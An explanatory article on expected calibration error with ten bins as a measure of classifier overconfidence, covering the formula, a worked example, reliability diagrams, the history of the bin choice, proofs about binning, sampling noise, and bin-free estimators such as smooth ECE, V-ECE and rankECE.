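# Expected calibration error with ten bins as a measure of overconfidence

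## How expected calibration error is computed with ten bins

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far a classifier's confidence is from its accuracy, with lower scores being better. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into "cat" and "dog", and most modern classifiers give a probability for every class. To compute ECE, a researcher groups the predictions on a test set by confidence into bins, often ten, measures the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps. Researchers use ECE mainly to compare methods for making neural networks' probabilities trustworthy, which matters where people must decide when to overrule a classifier, as a doctor might with a doubtful automated diagnosis.

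### Confidence, calibration and the methods under comparison

Confidence has a narrow meaning here. It is the probability that a classifier gives to the class it predicts, its top class. A network that gives "cat" 0.78, "dog" 0.12 and "toad" 0.10 predicts a cat with confidence 0.78. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the predictions made with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. When confidence is higher than accuracy the classifier is overconfident, and when it is lower the classifier is underconfident. Subtracting accuracy from mean confidence gives the signed gap, which is positive for overconfidence. (Usage varies a little. Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020), in *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, define overconfidence as the average confidence on wrong predictions alone, and by that definition even a perfectly calibrated classifier has some.)

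Most later work starts from the finding that modern networks tend to be overconfident. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared an old five-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer one was right more often, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. They attribute this partly to training. Networks learn by minimising log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower this loss by raising its confidence. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on those images rose.

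A single network produces a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The simplest approach uses these probabilities directly as the network's confidence. Temperature scaling first divides every raw score by a single number T. With two classes and raw scores of 2 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 0.88; with T = 2, the scores become 1 and 0 and the probability drops to 0.73. The order of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. One chooses T to minimise log loss on held-out data. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* introduced temperature scaling as a way to adjust a network's confidence, and it has since become a standard baseline. For example, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gives results with and without it because differences in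 overall confidence level can hide other trends between models.

An ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several separately trained networks. If three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.60, the ensemble gives it 0.75. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) used ten networks per ensemble, each trained on the whole data set from its own random starting point.

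Their comparison focused on distribution shift, a difference between a model's test data and its training data. They made the shifted images by blurring or otherwise corrupting ordinary test images, in 16 ways and at five intensities. Accuracy falls on such images, and ideally confidence falls with it. Temperature scaling has an obvious weakness here, because Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data used to choose T come from the same distribution as the test data.

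### The formula and a worked example

What one would like to know is the true calibration error: the average gap between confidence and the actual chance of being correct at that exact confidence. No finite test set can give it directly. Confidence is a continuous quantity, so hardly any two predictions share the same value, and a single prediction at 0.8137 is simply right or wrong. Binning gets round this by pooling predictions with similar confidence. With n predictions in M bins, where B<sub>m</sub> is the set of predictions in bin m, the formula in the version of Guo and colleagues is

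$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Expected calibration error is computed from each prediction's top class and the confidence assigned to it. Each prediction goes into the bin that contains its confidence. With ten equal-width bins, a prediction with confidence 0.86 goes into the bin from 0.8 to 0.9. For each bin, acc is the share of predictions that are correct, and conf is the mean confidence. The expected calibration error is the sum of the absolute differences between acc and conf, each weighted by the bin's share of all predictions.

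Suppose a single network has made 1,000 predictions (the numbers are invented):

| Bin | Predictions | Correct | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.5 (five bins) | 0 | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 50 | 25 | 0.55 | 0.50 | +0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 50 | 27 | 0.65 | 0.54 | +0.11 | 0.0055 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 62 | 0.75 | 0.62 | +0.13 | 0.0130 |
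| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 142 | 0.86 | 0.71 | +0.15 | 0.0300 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 600 | 528 | 0.97 | 0.88 | +0.09 | 0.0540 |
| All | 1,000 | 784 | 0.889 | 0.784 | +0.105 | **0.105** |

The fourth filled bin, for example, has a gap of 0.15 and holds a fifth of the predictions, so it adds 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03. The total is 0.105, which papers often print as 10.5%. That would be rather poor but not unusual. Guo and colleagues found values between 4% and 10% for most of the networks they tested before recalibration, and 16.5% for their 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling reduced that 16.5% to 1.3% without changing the network's error rate of 27.8%.

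A related statistic, maximum calibration error, takes the largest gap instead of the weighted average. Here it is 0.15.

The formula doesn't specify which bin a prediction on a boundary belongs to. Guo and colleagues exclude the left edge of each bin and include the right one, while Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers*, do the reverse. The choice makes no noticeable difference on a large test set with continuous confidences, but it can matter a good deal on a small one. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, teaches the calculation with a toy example of nine predictions, including a correct one with a confidence of exactly 0.70. With ten bins, the ECE is 0.176 if that prediction goes in the bin below 0.70 and 0.236 if it goes in the bin above.

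### Reading the same numbers as a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against mean confidence, bin by bin. The dotted diagonal marks perfect calibration, and the circles are the five filled bins of the table, rounded to the grid:

```
accuracy
1.00 |                                        .
0.95 |                                    .
0.90 |                                .     o
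0.85 |                            .
0.80 |                        .
0.75 |                    .
0.70 |                .            o
0.65 |            .
0.60 |        .           o
0.55 |    .       o
0.50 |.   o
     +-----------------------------------------
     0.5     0.6     0.7     0.8     0.9     1.0   confidence
count     50      50     100     200     600
```

All five circles lie below the diagonal. Since accuracy is on the vertical axis, the network was overconfident in every bin, meaning it was right less often than its confidence implied. If the axes were swapped, overconfidence would put the circles above the diagonal.

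The rule also works only when the horizontal axis shows top-class confidence. Many diagrams for two-class problems instead show the probability of one fixed class, such as "disease". Suppose a classifier gives each patient in a group a 10% probability of disease, and 5% of them have it. The group's point lies below the diagonal, but the classifier is underconfident, because it predicts "healthy" for these patients with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.95.

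The row of counts under the plot is needed because, as Guo and colleagues warn, a reliability diagram does not show what proportion of the predictions falls in each bin, and ECE depends on those proportions. If the counts in the example were reversed, with 600 predictions in the lowest filled bin and 50 in the highest, ECE would drop from 0.105 to 0.077 while every circle stayed in the same place. Careful researchers therefore print a histogram of confidence above or below the diagram.

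Kängsepp and colleagues point out that gaps look wrong when one places each point horizontally at the centre of its bin instead of at the bin's mean confidence. In the example, the top bin, which counts most, has its centre at 0.95 but a mean confidence of 0.97, so a plot at the centre would show a gap of 0.07 instead of 0.09.

Unlike the diagram, ECE does not show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, because the absolute value in the formula removes the sign of each gap. Suppose the three lowest circles were as far above the diagonal as they are now below it, at accuracies of 0.60, 0.76 and 0.88. The network would then be underconfident in three bins and overconfident in two. ECE would still be 0.105, but the signed gap over all predictions would fall to 0.063 because some of the errors would offset each other. The overall signed gap is never larger in size than ECE, and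 the two are equal in size when all the bins err in the same direction, as in the original table. ECE alone therefore measures only miscalibration, and showing that a network is overconfident requires the signed gaps or the diagram.

ECE also ignores every probability except the highest. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) object in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that this leaves K − 1 probabilities unchecked when there are K classes. Their example is a physician who cares about the second or third most likely disease. Pavlovic gives the example of a self-driving car with two models that assign the same confidence to "no creature" but split the remainder differently between "person" and "animal". ECE treats the two outputs as identical.

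### What ten equal-width bins imply

Ten equal-width bins are each 0.1 wide, so predictions with confidence 0.91 and 0.999 fall in the same bin. The calculation compares only the bin's average confidence with its accuracy, so opposite errors within the bin can cancel. This would hardly matter for a weather forecaster but might for a network, since those two predictions claim error rates of 9% and 0.1%.

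Several of the ten bins may be empty. With two classes, the top class always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the five lower bins are empty (apart from exact ties at 0.5, if boundary values go in the bin below). With ten classes, the minimum is 0.1, so only the lowest bin is ruled out in this way. An empty bin has a weight of zero and doesn't affect the sum, but it leaves fewer bins to separate the predictions.

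An accurate network makes most of its predictions with high confidence. In the worked example, 600 of the 1,000 predictions fall in the top bin, between 0.9 and 1.0. That bin contributes 0.054 of the 0.105 ECE, or about half, and the top two bins together contribute 80%. Nixon and colleagues describe this as typical, because one or two bins usually contribute most of the score when the common choice of 10 to 20 bins is used. A network with 99% accuracy would have even more of its predictions in the top bin, so its ten-bin ECE would be close to the difference between its average confidence and average accuracy.

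Because the counts are uneven, accuracy is also measured much more precisely in some bins than in others. The lowest filled bin has 50 predictions and an accuracy of 0.50, so the standard error of its accuracy is about 0.07 and its gap of 0.05 could easily be chance. In the bin with 600 predictions and an accuracy of 0.88, the standard error is about 0.013, so the gap of 0.09 is far too large to be chance.

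The usual alternative is equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions. For the 1,000 predictions above, each of the ten bins would hold 100, and six would lie between 0.9 and 1.0, where equal-width binning has only one. Ovadia and colleagues note the advantage that the estimation error is roughly the same in every bin. The drawback is that the bin edges depend on the model, so two networks scored on the same test set no longer share the same bins.

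### Where ten and fifteen come from

The reliability diagram comes from weather forecasting and is older than expected calibration error. Kängsepp and colleagues credit it to Murphy and Winkler (1977), while machine-learning papers more often cite a 1983 article by DeGroot and Fienberg on comparing forecasters. A forecaster who gives the chance of rain only in tenths needs no bins, since many days share each stated value. Bins became necessary for methods whose probabilities can take any value. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* calls this practice "binning and counting" and describes the choice of the number of bins as typically arbitrary. Its first illustration uses ten equally spaced bins for daily rain forecasts at Niamey, Niger.

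ECE appeared under that name in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2014), where the formula sums over bins 1 to 10. *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, published by the same three researchers in 2015, is the reference almost everyone cites. It gives the sum with a general number of bins, K, and sets K to 10 in its experiments.

How they formed the ten bins is harder to establish. Both papers describe the predictions as "sorted and partitioned" into bins, but neither specifies equal width or equal mass. If anything, the wording suggests equal mass, because a few pages earlier the same authors use nearly the same words for histogram binning, a different procedure that partitions the sorted predictions into subsets "of equal size". But they leave out the equal size when they define ECE, and that could be deliberate. Later writers have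 mostly read the definition as equal width. Guo and colleagues attribute ECE to the 2015 paper and describe its bins as equally spaced, and Pavlovic does much the same. Nixon and colleagues call the original ambiguous on this point, and they seem to be right.

The original also binned a slightly different quantity, the probability of the positive class in two-class problems, so all ten bins from 0 to 1 were in use. Guo and colleagues switched to top-class confidence, which makes ECE applicable to 100 or 1,000 classes. They also settled on equal-width bins and used 15 of them in their tables, so each bin is about 0.067 wide and the top one starts at 0.933. Later work on neural networks followed their paper, and 15 bins became a convention alongside 10.

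Software packages still differ in how they set the bins. TensorFlow's *tfp.stats.expected_calibration_error* implements the 2017 formula and requires the user to choose the number of bins, suggesting 10 as an example. The Python package calzone's *Exepected Calibration Error(ECE) and Maximum Calibration Error (MCE)* describes ten equal-width bins as traditional and equal-mass bins as an option. PyHealth, a library for medical data, defaults to 20 bins. The R function CalibratR's *getECE* defaults to 10, but its help page repeats the ambiguity of 2015, describing the bins as equal-width in one place and equal-frequency in another.

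Applied papers also vary in their binning. Among those from 2026, *Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition* uses ten equal-mass bins and *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* uses fifteen. An ECE value is therefore incomplete without the number and type of bins, and values from different papers may not be comparable even on the same test set.

### Why a low score does not make a useful model

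A classifier can easily get an ECE of zero without learning anything. In Pavlovic's example, seven of ten pictures show cats, two show dogs and one shows a toad. A classifier that answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.7 is right 70% of the time, so its confidence equals its accuracy and its ECE is 0. Wenger and colleagues make the same point with a balanced two-class problem and a classifier that always answers 0.5. Both classifiers ignore the input and report the base rate, which is the overall frequency of the class. They lack sharpness, which means making predictions that differ from case to case and come close to 0 or 1 when the evidence allows it.

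ECE is not a proper scoring rule, which is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. The Brier score (the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes) and log loss are both proper. Suppose the worked example came from a balanced two-class problem and, for simplicity, that every prediction in a bin has the bin's mean confidence. The network then has a Brier score of 0.165 and a log loss of 0.55, while a classifier that always answers 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.69. Lower is better on both, so the overconfident network ranks higher. That is surely the right ranking, because the network gets 78% of cases right and the other classifier is guessing. ECE reverses the ranking, since the guessing classifier has an ECE of 0 and the network has an ECE of 0.105.

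The main reason to keep ECE rather than use only a proper score is that a proper score mixes calibration with other quantities. Ovadia and colleagues give the standard decomposition of the Brier score as uncertainty (how variable the outcomes are) minus resolution (how far the predictions separate easy cases from hard ones) plus reliability (the calibration part). In the worked example, the reliability term is only 0.012 of the 0.165. Correcting every bin perfectly would reduce ECE from 0.105 to 0 but the Brier score only from 0.165 to 0.153, a change that a small difference in accuracy between two networks could hide. Log loss can also put too much weight on very small probabilities, and the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events. Nixon and colleagues add that networks are trained on proper scores and still come out miscalibrated, so it makes sense to measure calibration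 separately.

ECE therefore belongs alongside metrics that do not depend on binning, and the more careful users report both. calzone comes with advice to use them together. The attrition paper gives the Brier score, ECE and a reliability diagram for each of its four classifiers, and the Brier score and ECE rank the classifiers in the same order. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* adds a calibration slope, which comes from fitting a logistic curve to the outcomes without any bins. A slope below 1 indicates overconfidence, whereas ECE uses absolute values and so does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

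## What proofs show about binning

Most of the effects of binning follow from a short rewriting of the formula for ECE. Give each prediction a residual, which is 1 minus its confidence if the prediction is correct and 0 minus its confidence if it is wrong. A correct prediction with confidence 0.86 has a residual of 0.14, and a wrong one has a residual of −0.86. A bin's accuracy times its number of predictions is the number correct, and its mean confidence times the same number is the sum of its confidences. The counts in the original formula therefore cancel, which leaves

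$$\mathrm{ECE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Bigl|\sum_{i\in B_m}(c_i-p_i)\Bigr|$$

where N is the total number of predictions, c<sub>i</sub> is 1 if prediction i is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and p<sub>i</sub> is its confidence. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, state this identity outright. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, rely on it in their proofs, partly because an empty bin then adds zero and nobody has to define its accuracy.

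In the worked example with 1,000 predictions, the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 has 142 correct predictions and confidences that add up to 172. Its residuals sum to −30, so it contributes 30/1,000 = 0.03 to the calibration error, as before. The residual sums for the five filled bins are −2.5, −5.5, −13, −30 and −54.

### Splitting and merging bins

Splitting a bin never lowers ECE. If a bin's residuals sum to −3 and splitting it gives sums of −10 and 7, the bin's contribution (before dividing by N) rises from 3 to 17. If the split gives −1 and −2, the contribution stays at 3. The contribution can't fall, because |a + b| is never more than |a| + |b|. Twenty equal-width bins cut each of the ten bins in half, so on the same predictions the twenty-bin score is at least as high as the ten-bin score.

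Going from ten bins to fifteen can raise or lower the score, because some of the new bins combine pieces of neighbouring old ones. The edges of fifteen bins lie at multiples of 1/15, and between 0 and 1 they match the edges of ten bins only at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. In general, we can say only that both scores lie between the five-bin score and the thirty-bin score, since splitting five bins can produce either set and splitting either set can produce thirty.

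Merging bins can only lower ECE or leave it unchanged. If all the bins are merged into one, ECE becomes the absolute value of the sum of all residuals, divided by N, which is the size of the overall signed gap. ECE is therefore never smaller than the size of that gap, whatever the bins, and the two are equal when all the bins err in the same direction, because their gaps don't cancel. In the worked example, fifteen or twenty bins would therefore also give 0.105, as long as no new bin was underconfident.

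The choice of bins hardly matters for a model that is overconfident at every level of confidence. It begins to matter when a model is overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others, or is so close to calibrated that chance determines the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy.

### Cancellation inside a bin

Nixon and colleagues give an extreme example of opposite errors cancelling within a bin. A two-class model makes 450 predictions with confidence 0.52, all wrong, and 550 with confidence 0.58, all correct. With ten bins, all 1,000 fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6. The residuals sum to −234 for the wrong predictions and 231 for the correct ones, so ECE is 3/1,000 = 0.003, which would indicate almost perfect calibration. With twenty bins, an edge at 0.55 separates the two groups, so nothing cancels and ECE is 465/1,000 = 0.465. Fifteen bins also give 0.465, because an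 edge at 0.533 separates the groups.

A real network is unlikely to go from always wrong to always right between 0.52 and 0.58, but milder cancellation is easy to imagine, especially in the top bin, where an accurate network makes most of its predictions. Suppose 300 predictions have confidence 0.92 and accuracy 0.95, and 300 more have confidence 0.99 and accuracy 0.96. Their residuals sum to 9 and −9, so a bin from 0.9 to 1.0 contributes nothing to ECE, although confidence is off by 0.03 in both groups. Nixon and colleagues worry that when a new method lowers ECE, one cannot tell from the score whether calibration improved or more errors cancelled. They also found that the ranking of recalibration methods could change with the number of bins.

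Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that cancellation always works in the model's favour. Their Proposition 3.3 compares a model with its binned version, which replaces each confidence with the mean confidence in its bin. With unlimited data, so that there is no sampling noise, the binned version never has a higher calibration error than the original. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which for absolute values amounts to the rule about splitting bins. The binned error in a bin is the absolute value of the average gap, while the true error is the average of the absolute gaps at each exact confidence, and the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average absolute value. Finer bins nested inside the old ones therefore give a tighter lower limit on the true error. (Their main definition squares the gaps and takes a root at the end, but the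 proof covers absolute gaps too.)

The binned error can be far below the true error. For any set of bins fixed in advance, Kumar and colleagues (Example 3.2) construct data on which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49, about the largest possible for forecasts near 0.5. The model forecasts the probability of an event, and its forecasts are spread evenly over a tiny interval around 0.5. Within each bin, the event always happens for the lower forecasts and never happens for the higher ones. They place the dividing point so that the share of events in the bin equals the mean forecast, giving the bin an error of 0. But at any exact forecast the outcome is certain, so a forecast near 0.5 misses it by nearly 0.5.

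Once the bins are fixed, one can construct data on which they fail, whether there are ten bins or a million. The example therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for all data, though it does not show that finer bins fail on any given data set. The same limit applies to methods other than binning. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, give a precise version, adapted from *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). If a model's forecasts can take any value in some interval around 0.5, then for every method of estimating the average squared gap there are data on which the method's average estimate is off by at least 0.125, however large the test set. This is about half the largest possible squared gap, which cannot be much more than 0.25 for forecasts near 0.5.

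Estimating the true error therefore requires an assumption about how smoothly accuracy varies with confidence, and Kumar and colleagues point out that nobody can verify such an assumption in practice. They avoid the problem by changing the model. Their scaling-binning calibrator first fits a smooth correction, as temperature scaling does, and then replaces each corrected probability with the average for its bin. The model then outputs only a limited set of values, each of which recurs often enough to check, but its predictions become slightly less sharp.

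### Bin edges and a jump in the true error

Cancellation depends on the position of the bin edges as well as the number of bins. For example, ECE can be computed from the probabilities a model gives to an event, such as rain, instead of from its top-class confidence. Suppose the event never occurs in 500 cases with a forecast of 0.499 and always occurs in another 500 with a forecast of 0.501. With ten bins, the edge at 0.5 separates the groups, the residuals sum to −249.5 and 249.5, and ECE is 0.499. With fifteen bins, both groups fall in the bin from 0.467 to 0.533, the sums cancel, and ECE is 0. In the example from Nixon and colleagues, the same change from ten bins to fifteen raised the score instead, from 0.003 to 0.465.

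This does not happen at 0.5 with top-class confidence, because a forecast of 0.499 for rain counts as a prediction of "no rain" with confidence 0.501, and all 1,000 predictions would be correct. It can happen at other bin edges. If 300 predictions with confidence 0.699 are all wrong and 700 with confidence 0.701 are all right, ECE is 0.419 with ten bins and 0.0004 with fifteen.

By definition, 0.499 is the true calibration error and not an artefact of where the bin edge falls, because the event never occurs when the forecast is 0.499. But the event occurs in half of all cases, so moving every forecast by 0.001, to exactly 0.5, would make the model perfectly calibrated and reduce the true error from 0.499 to 0. The true calibration error is therefore discontinuous, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in the forecasts can change it by a large amount.

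*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives an example in which the forecasts vary continuously. A number X is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the event occurs exactly when X is between 0.25 and 0.75. A model that always answers 0.5 has a true error of 0. If the forecast instead rises very slightly with X, from just below 0.5 to just above it, each forecast corresponds to a single value of X, which determines the outcome. The true error is then exactly 1/2, however small the slope. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) lists this discontinuity and the difficulty of estimation as the main faults of ECE, a term it uses for the true error, as theoretical papers often do.

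Whether the jump is a fault depends on what one wants to know. The forecasts 0.499 and 0.501 separate the two kinds of case perfectly, and anyone who knew this could predict every outcome. But hardly anyone would act differently on 0.499 than on 0.501, so a score near 0 seems more sensible for people who use the forecasts without adjusting them.

### Measures without bins

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022), by Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran, starts from that second view. Its central quantity, the distance from calibration, is the smallest average change in a model's forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the example with 0.499 and 0.501, this distance is at most 0.001, because moving every forecast to 0.5 would calibrate them perfectly.

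The distance is never larger than the true calibration error. Replacing each forecast with the actual frequency of the event at that forecast makes the forecasts calibrated, and the average change is exactly the true calibration error. The distance is the smallest average change that does this. A low true error therefore guarantees that a model is close to calibrated. The converse fails, since a model can be within 0.001 of calibrated and have a true error of nearly 1/2. According to *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), this failure prompted the theory.

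Błasiok and Nakkiran then proposed smooth ECE, a similar score that can be computed from a test set. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes the method. Smooth ECE spreads each residual over nearby confidences with bell-shaped weights (a Gaussian kernel), instead of adding up residuals between fixed bin edges. Residuals at 0.499 and 0.501 then largely cancel, while residuals at 0.3 and 0.7 do not. The method reflects any weight that would fall below 0 or above 1 back into that range. The score is the total size of the smoothed residuals divided by the number of predictions.

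A wide kernel cancels more than a narrow one, so the score depends on the kernel's width, much as binned error depends on the number of bins. Błasiok and Nakkiran avoid an arbitrary choice by requiring the width to equal the score it produces, and a binary search finds that value. In the example with 0.499 and 0.501, it is about 0.02, which is well above the distance of 0.001 but far below 0.499, and it doesn't depend on any bin edges.

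*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) criticizes smooth ECE because its diagrams don't show sharpness. In the paper's tests, this made it hard to choose between two recalibration methods that differed mainly in how much sharpness they gave up. A smoothed score is also a different quantity from the true calibration error, so it doesn't measure how far confidence is from accuracy at each exact confidence.

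*How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) proposes a measure that stays closer to the original ECE. It adds a little random noise to a model's raw scores before turning them into probabilities, which makes the true error continuous. The amount of noise plays the same role as the width of a kernel. On image classifiers, ordinary binned ECE stayed close to this continuous version, so the jumps established in the proofs may be rare in the networks that people test in practice.

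### Sampling noise

On a finite test set there is also an error in the opposite direction. Suppose that a model is perfectly calibrated and that a bin holds n predictions with confidences near 0.8. The share that turns out to be correct will differ from 0.8 by chance, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/n) = √(0.16/n). The deviations are positive about as often as negative, but ECE takes their absolute values, so they cannot offset each other across bins. The average absolute value of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard error. If all the bins are alike, the expected score is therefore

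$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ECE}]\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{0.16}{n}}$$

With 1,000 predictions in ten equal-mass bins, n is 100 and the expected ECE is 0.032, although the true error is 0. With 10,000 predictions it is 0.010. More bins mean fewer predictions in each, and the expected score grows with the square root of the number of bins:

| Predictions | 10 bins | 15 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
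| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.039 | 0.045 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| 50,000 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The noise also depends on the model. For a calibrated model with confidences near 0.95, the standard error is smaller, and 1,000 predictions in ten equal-mass bins give an expected ECE of 0.017, compared with 0.032 for confidences near 0.8. The less confident of two calibrated models will therefore tend to get the worse score. Equal-width bins can also reduce the noise when nearly all the confidences fall in one bin. The expected score for 1,000 predictions near 0.8 then drops to 0.010.

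Noise has little effect on the ECE of a badly calibrated model, because chance rarely reverses the sign of a large gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time, with 100 predictions in each of ten bins and confidences near 0.80, 0.82 and 0.90. Their true calibration errors are 0, 0.02 and 0.10, but their expected ECEs are about 0.032, 0.036 and 0.100. The difference between the two best-calibrated models shrinks from 0.02 to 0.004. Noise therefore makes it hardest to compare models that are already well calibrated, for instance after temperature scaling.

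The overall signed gap has no such upward bias, because it keeps the sign of each bin's gap, so chance deviations in different bins offset each other. For the calibrated model with confidences near 0.8, the signed gap averages 0, with a standard error of 0.013 for 1,000 predictions.

### How the best number of bins grows

ECE is too low with too few bins, because opposite errors cancel, and too high with too many, because of noise. Futami and Fujisawa show that ECE on a finite test set is, on average, at least as high as the binned error with unlimited data, and that this binned error is at most as high as the true error. ECE is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true error, even on average.

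They also bound each part. For M equal-width bins, the expected error from noise is at most √(2M ln 2/N). The error from binning is at most (1 + L)/M, where L limits how fast accuracy can change with confidence. If L is 1, for example, accuracy changes by at most 0.01 when confidence changes by 0.01. The data that Kumar and colleagues constructed have no such limit, because the outcome switches abruptly from certain to impossible. Adding bins lowers the bound on binning error but raises the bound on noise. The sum of the two bounds is smallest when the number of bins grows in proportion to the cube root of N. The sum then shrinks in inverse proportion to that cube root, so eight times as much data justifies twice as many bins and halves the bound on total error.

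The bound is more useful for deciding how the number of bins should grow with the test set than for choosing a particular number. With 1,000 predictions and L = 1, it is smallest at about 23 bins, but its value there is 0.27, far larger than most calibration errors people want to measure. If ten bins suit a test set of 1,000, the scaling implies that about 22 suit 10,000 and about 37 suit 50,000. Keeping ten bins as test sets grow therefore means accepting more cancellation in return for less noise.

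Futami and Fujisawa argue that the cube-root rate is the best any method can achieve under their assumption about L. If accuracy varies more smoothly than they assume, other methods can do better, but binning can't, because replacing a confidence with its bin's average always introduces an error of about one bin width.

Wrong labels also bias ECE, and without correction, neither changing the number of bins nor labelling more cases removes the bias. For test sets labelled by unreliable annotators, such as doctors who disagree about a scan, Hanada and Futami correct the labels before adding up the residuals. Suppose an annotator marks 80% of diseased cases as diseased, but also 10% of healthy ones. Her "diseased" then counts as (1 − 0.1)/0.7, or about 1.29, and her "healthy" as (0 − 0.1)/0.7, or about −0.14. These values average exactly 1 over the diseased cases and 0 over the healthy ones,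 so the sum in each bin is right on average. When the error rates are known, the best number of bins again grows with the cube root of the sample size.

### Estimators from 2026

Noise biases the estimate upward because taking an absolute value amounts to choosing each bin's sign after looking at its residuals, so that its contribution is always positive. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, choose the signs with different data. Their method splits the test set into five parts and uses four of them to fit a recalibration function, which estimates how often predictions of a given confidence are correct. It then adds up the residuals on the fifth part, with a plus sign where the function puts accuracy above confidence and a minus sign where it puts accuracy below. The method repeats this with each part held out in turn and averages the results.

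If the sign is right, a residual contributes the size of the true gap on average. If it is wrong, the residual contributes the same amount with a minus. The expected estimate can therefore never exceed the true calibration error, whatever recalibration function one uses, and for a perfectly calibrated model it is 0, where binned ECE gave 0.032. (In practice Berta and colleagues set negative estimates to 0, which brings back a little upward bias when the true error is very small.)

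Their theorem on bias shows that, for the absolute gap in a two-class problem, the shortfall is twice the average gap over all predictions, counting the gap as 0 wherever the function has the right sign. Suppose that in the worked example the function had the wrong sign only in the lowest filled bin. That bin contributes 0.0025 to the average gap, so the expected estimate would be 0.100 instead of 0.105. Mistakes are most likely where the gap is small, and there they lower the estimate only slightly. A crude recalibration function can therefore do well, because it only has to find whether the accuracy is above or below the confidence, not the accuracy itself. The default in V-ECE is temperature scaling followed by a correction from gradient-boosted decision trees, which takes about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 two-class predictions on a laptop.

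V-ECE also splits the error into overconfidence and underconfidence. In the variant of the worked example where the three lowest bins are underconfident, the true values would be 0.084 for overconfidence and 0.021 for underconfidence. Their sum is the ECE of 0.105, and their difference is the signed gap of 0.063. V-ECE's remaining weakness is that its estimate is too low on average. Berta and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator exists even in the simplest setting, so one has to choose between estimates that tend to be too high and estimates that tend to be too low. On realistic classifiers, they found that most methods that fit and score on the same data usually overestimate.

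Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE uses neither bins nor recalibration functions. It sorts the predictions by confidence, multiplies each residual by the next one in the list, and averages the products. The result estimates the average squared gap, so its square root is what should be compared with ECE. Multiplying neighbours works because their confidences are nearly equal while their chance errors are independent. Suppose a calibrated model makes two predictions with confidence 0.8. The product is 0.04 if both are correct (probability 0.64), −0.16 if only one is (0.32), and 0.64 if neither is (0.04), so the average is 0. If accuracy is 0.7 instead, the average is 0.01, the square of the 0.1 gap. Squaring a single residual would not work because the square is positive even when the model is calibrated.

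In the example from Nixon and colleagues, neighbours in the sorted list are almost always both wrong or both right, so the opposite errors have no chance to cancel. The rank estimate is 0.218, and the true average squared gap is 0.219. (This assumes tiny differences between the confidences, because the basic version of the method does not allow ties.)

Like V-ECE, rankECE never exceeds the true value on average. Its shortfall is at most (V + 1)/N, where V is the total amount the gap rises and falls as confidence goes from 0 to 1. Binning can fall much further short when the gap changes sign often. Chatterjee and Barber give an example in which a model's gap switches between 0.2 and −0.2 for 25 full cycles over the range of its forecasts, so the true squared error is 0.04. On 10,000 predictions the expected rank estimate is at least 0.038, while the squared error with ten bins is at most 0.016,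 even with unlimited data. They also show that noise biases the binned estimate of squared error upward by at most M/N, and by about M/(6N) for a calibrated model with forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1. Kumar and colleagues had already proposed subtracting an estimate of this noise from each squared gap, which works for squares but has no equally simple counterpart for absolute values.

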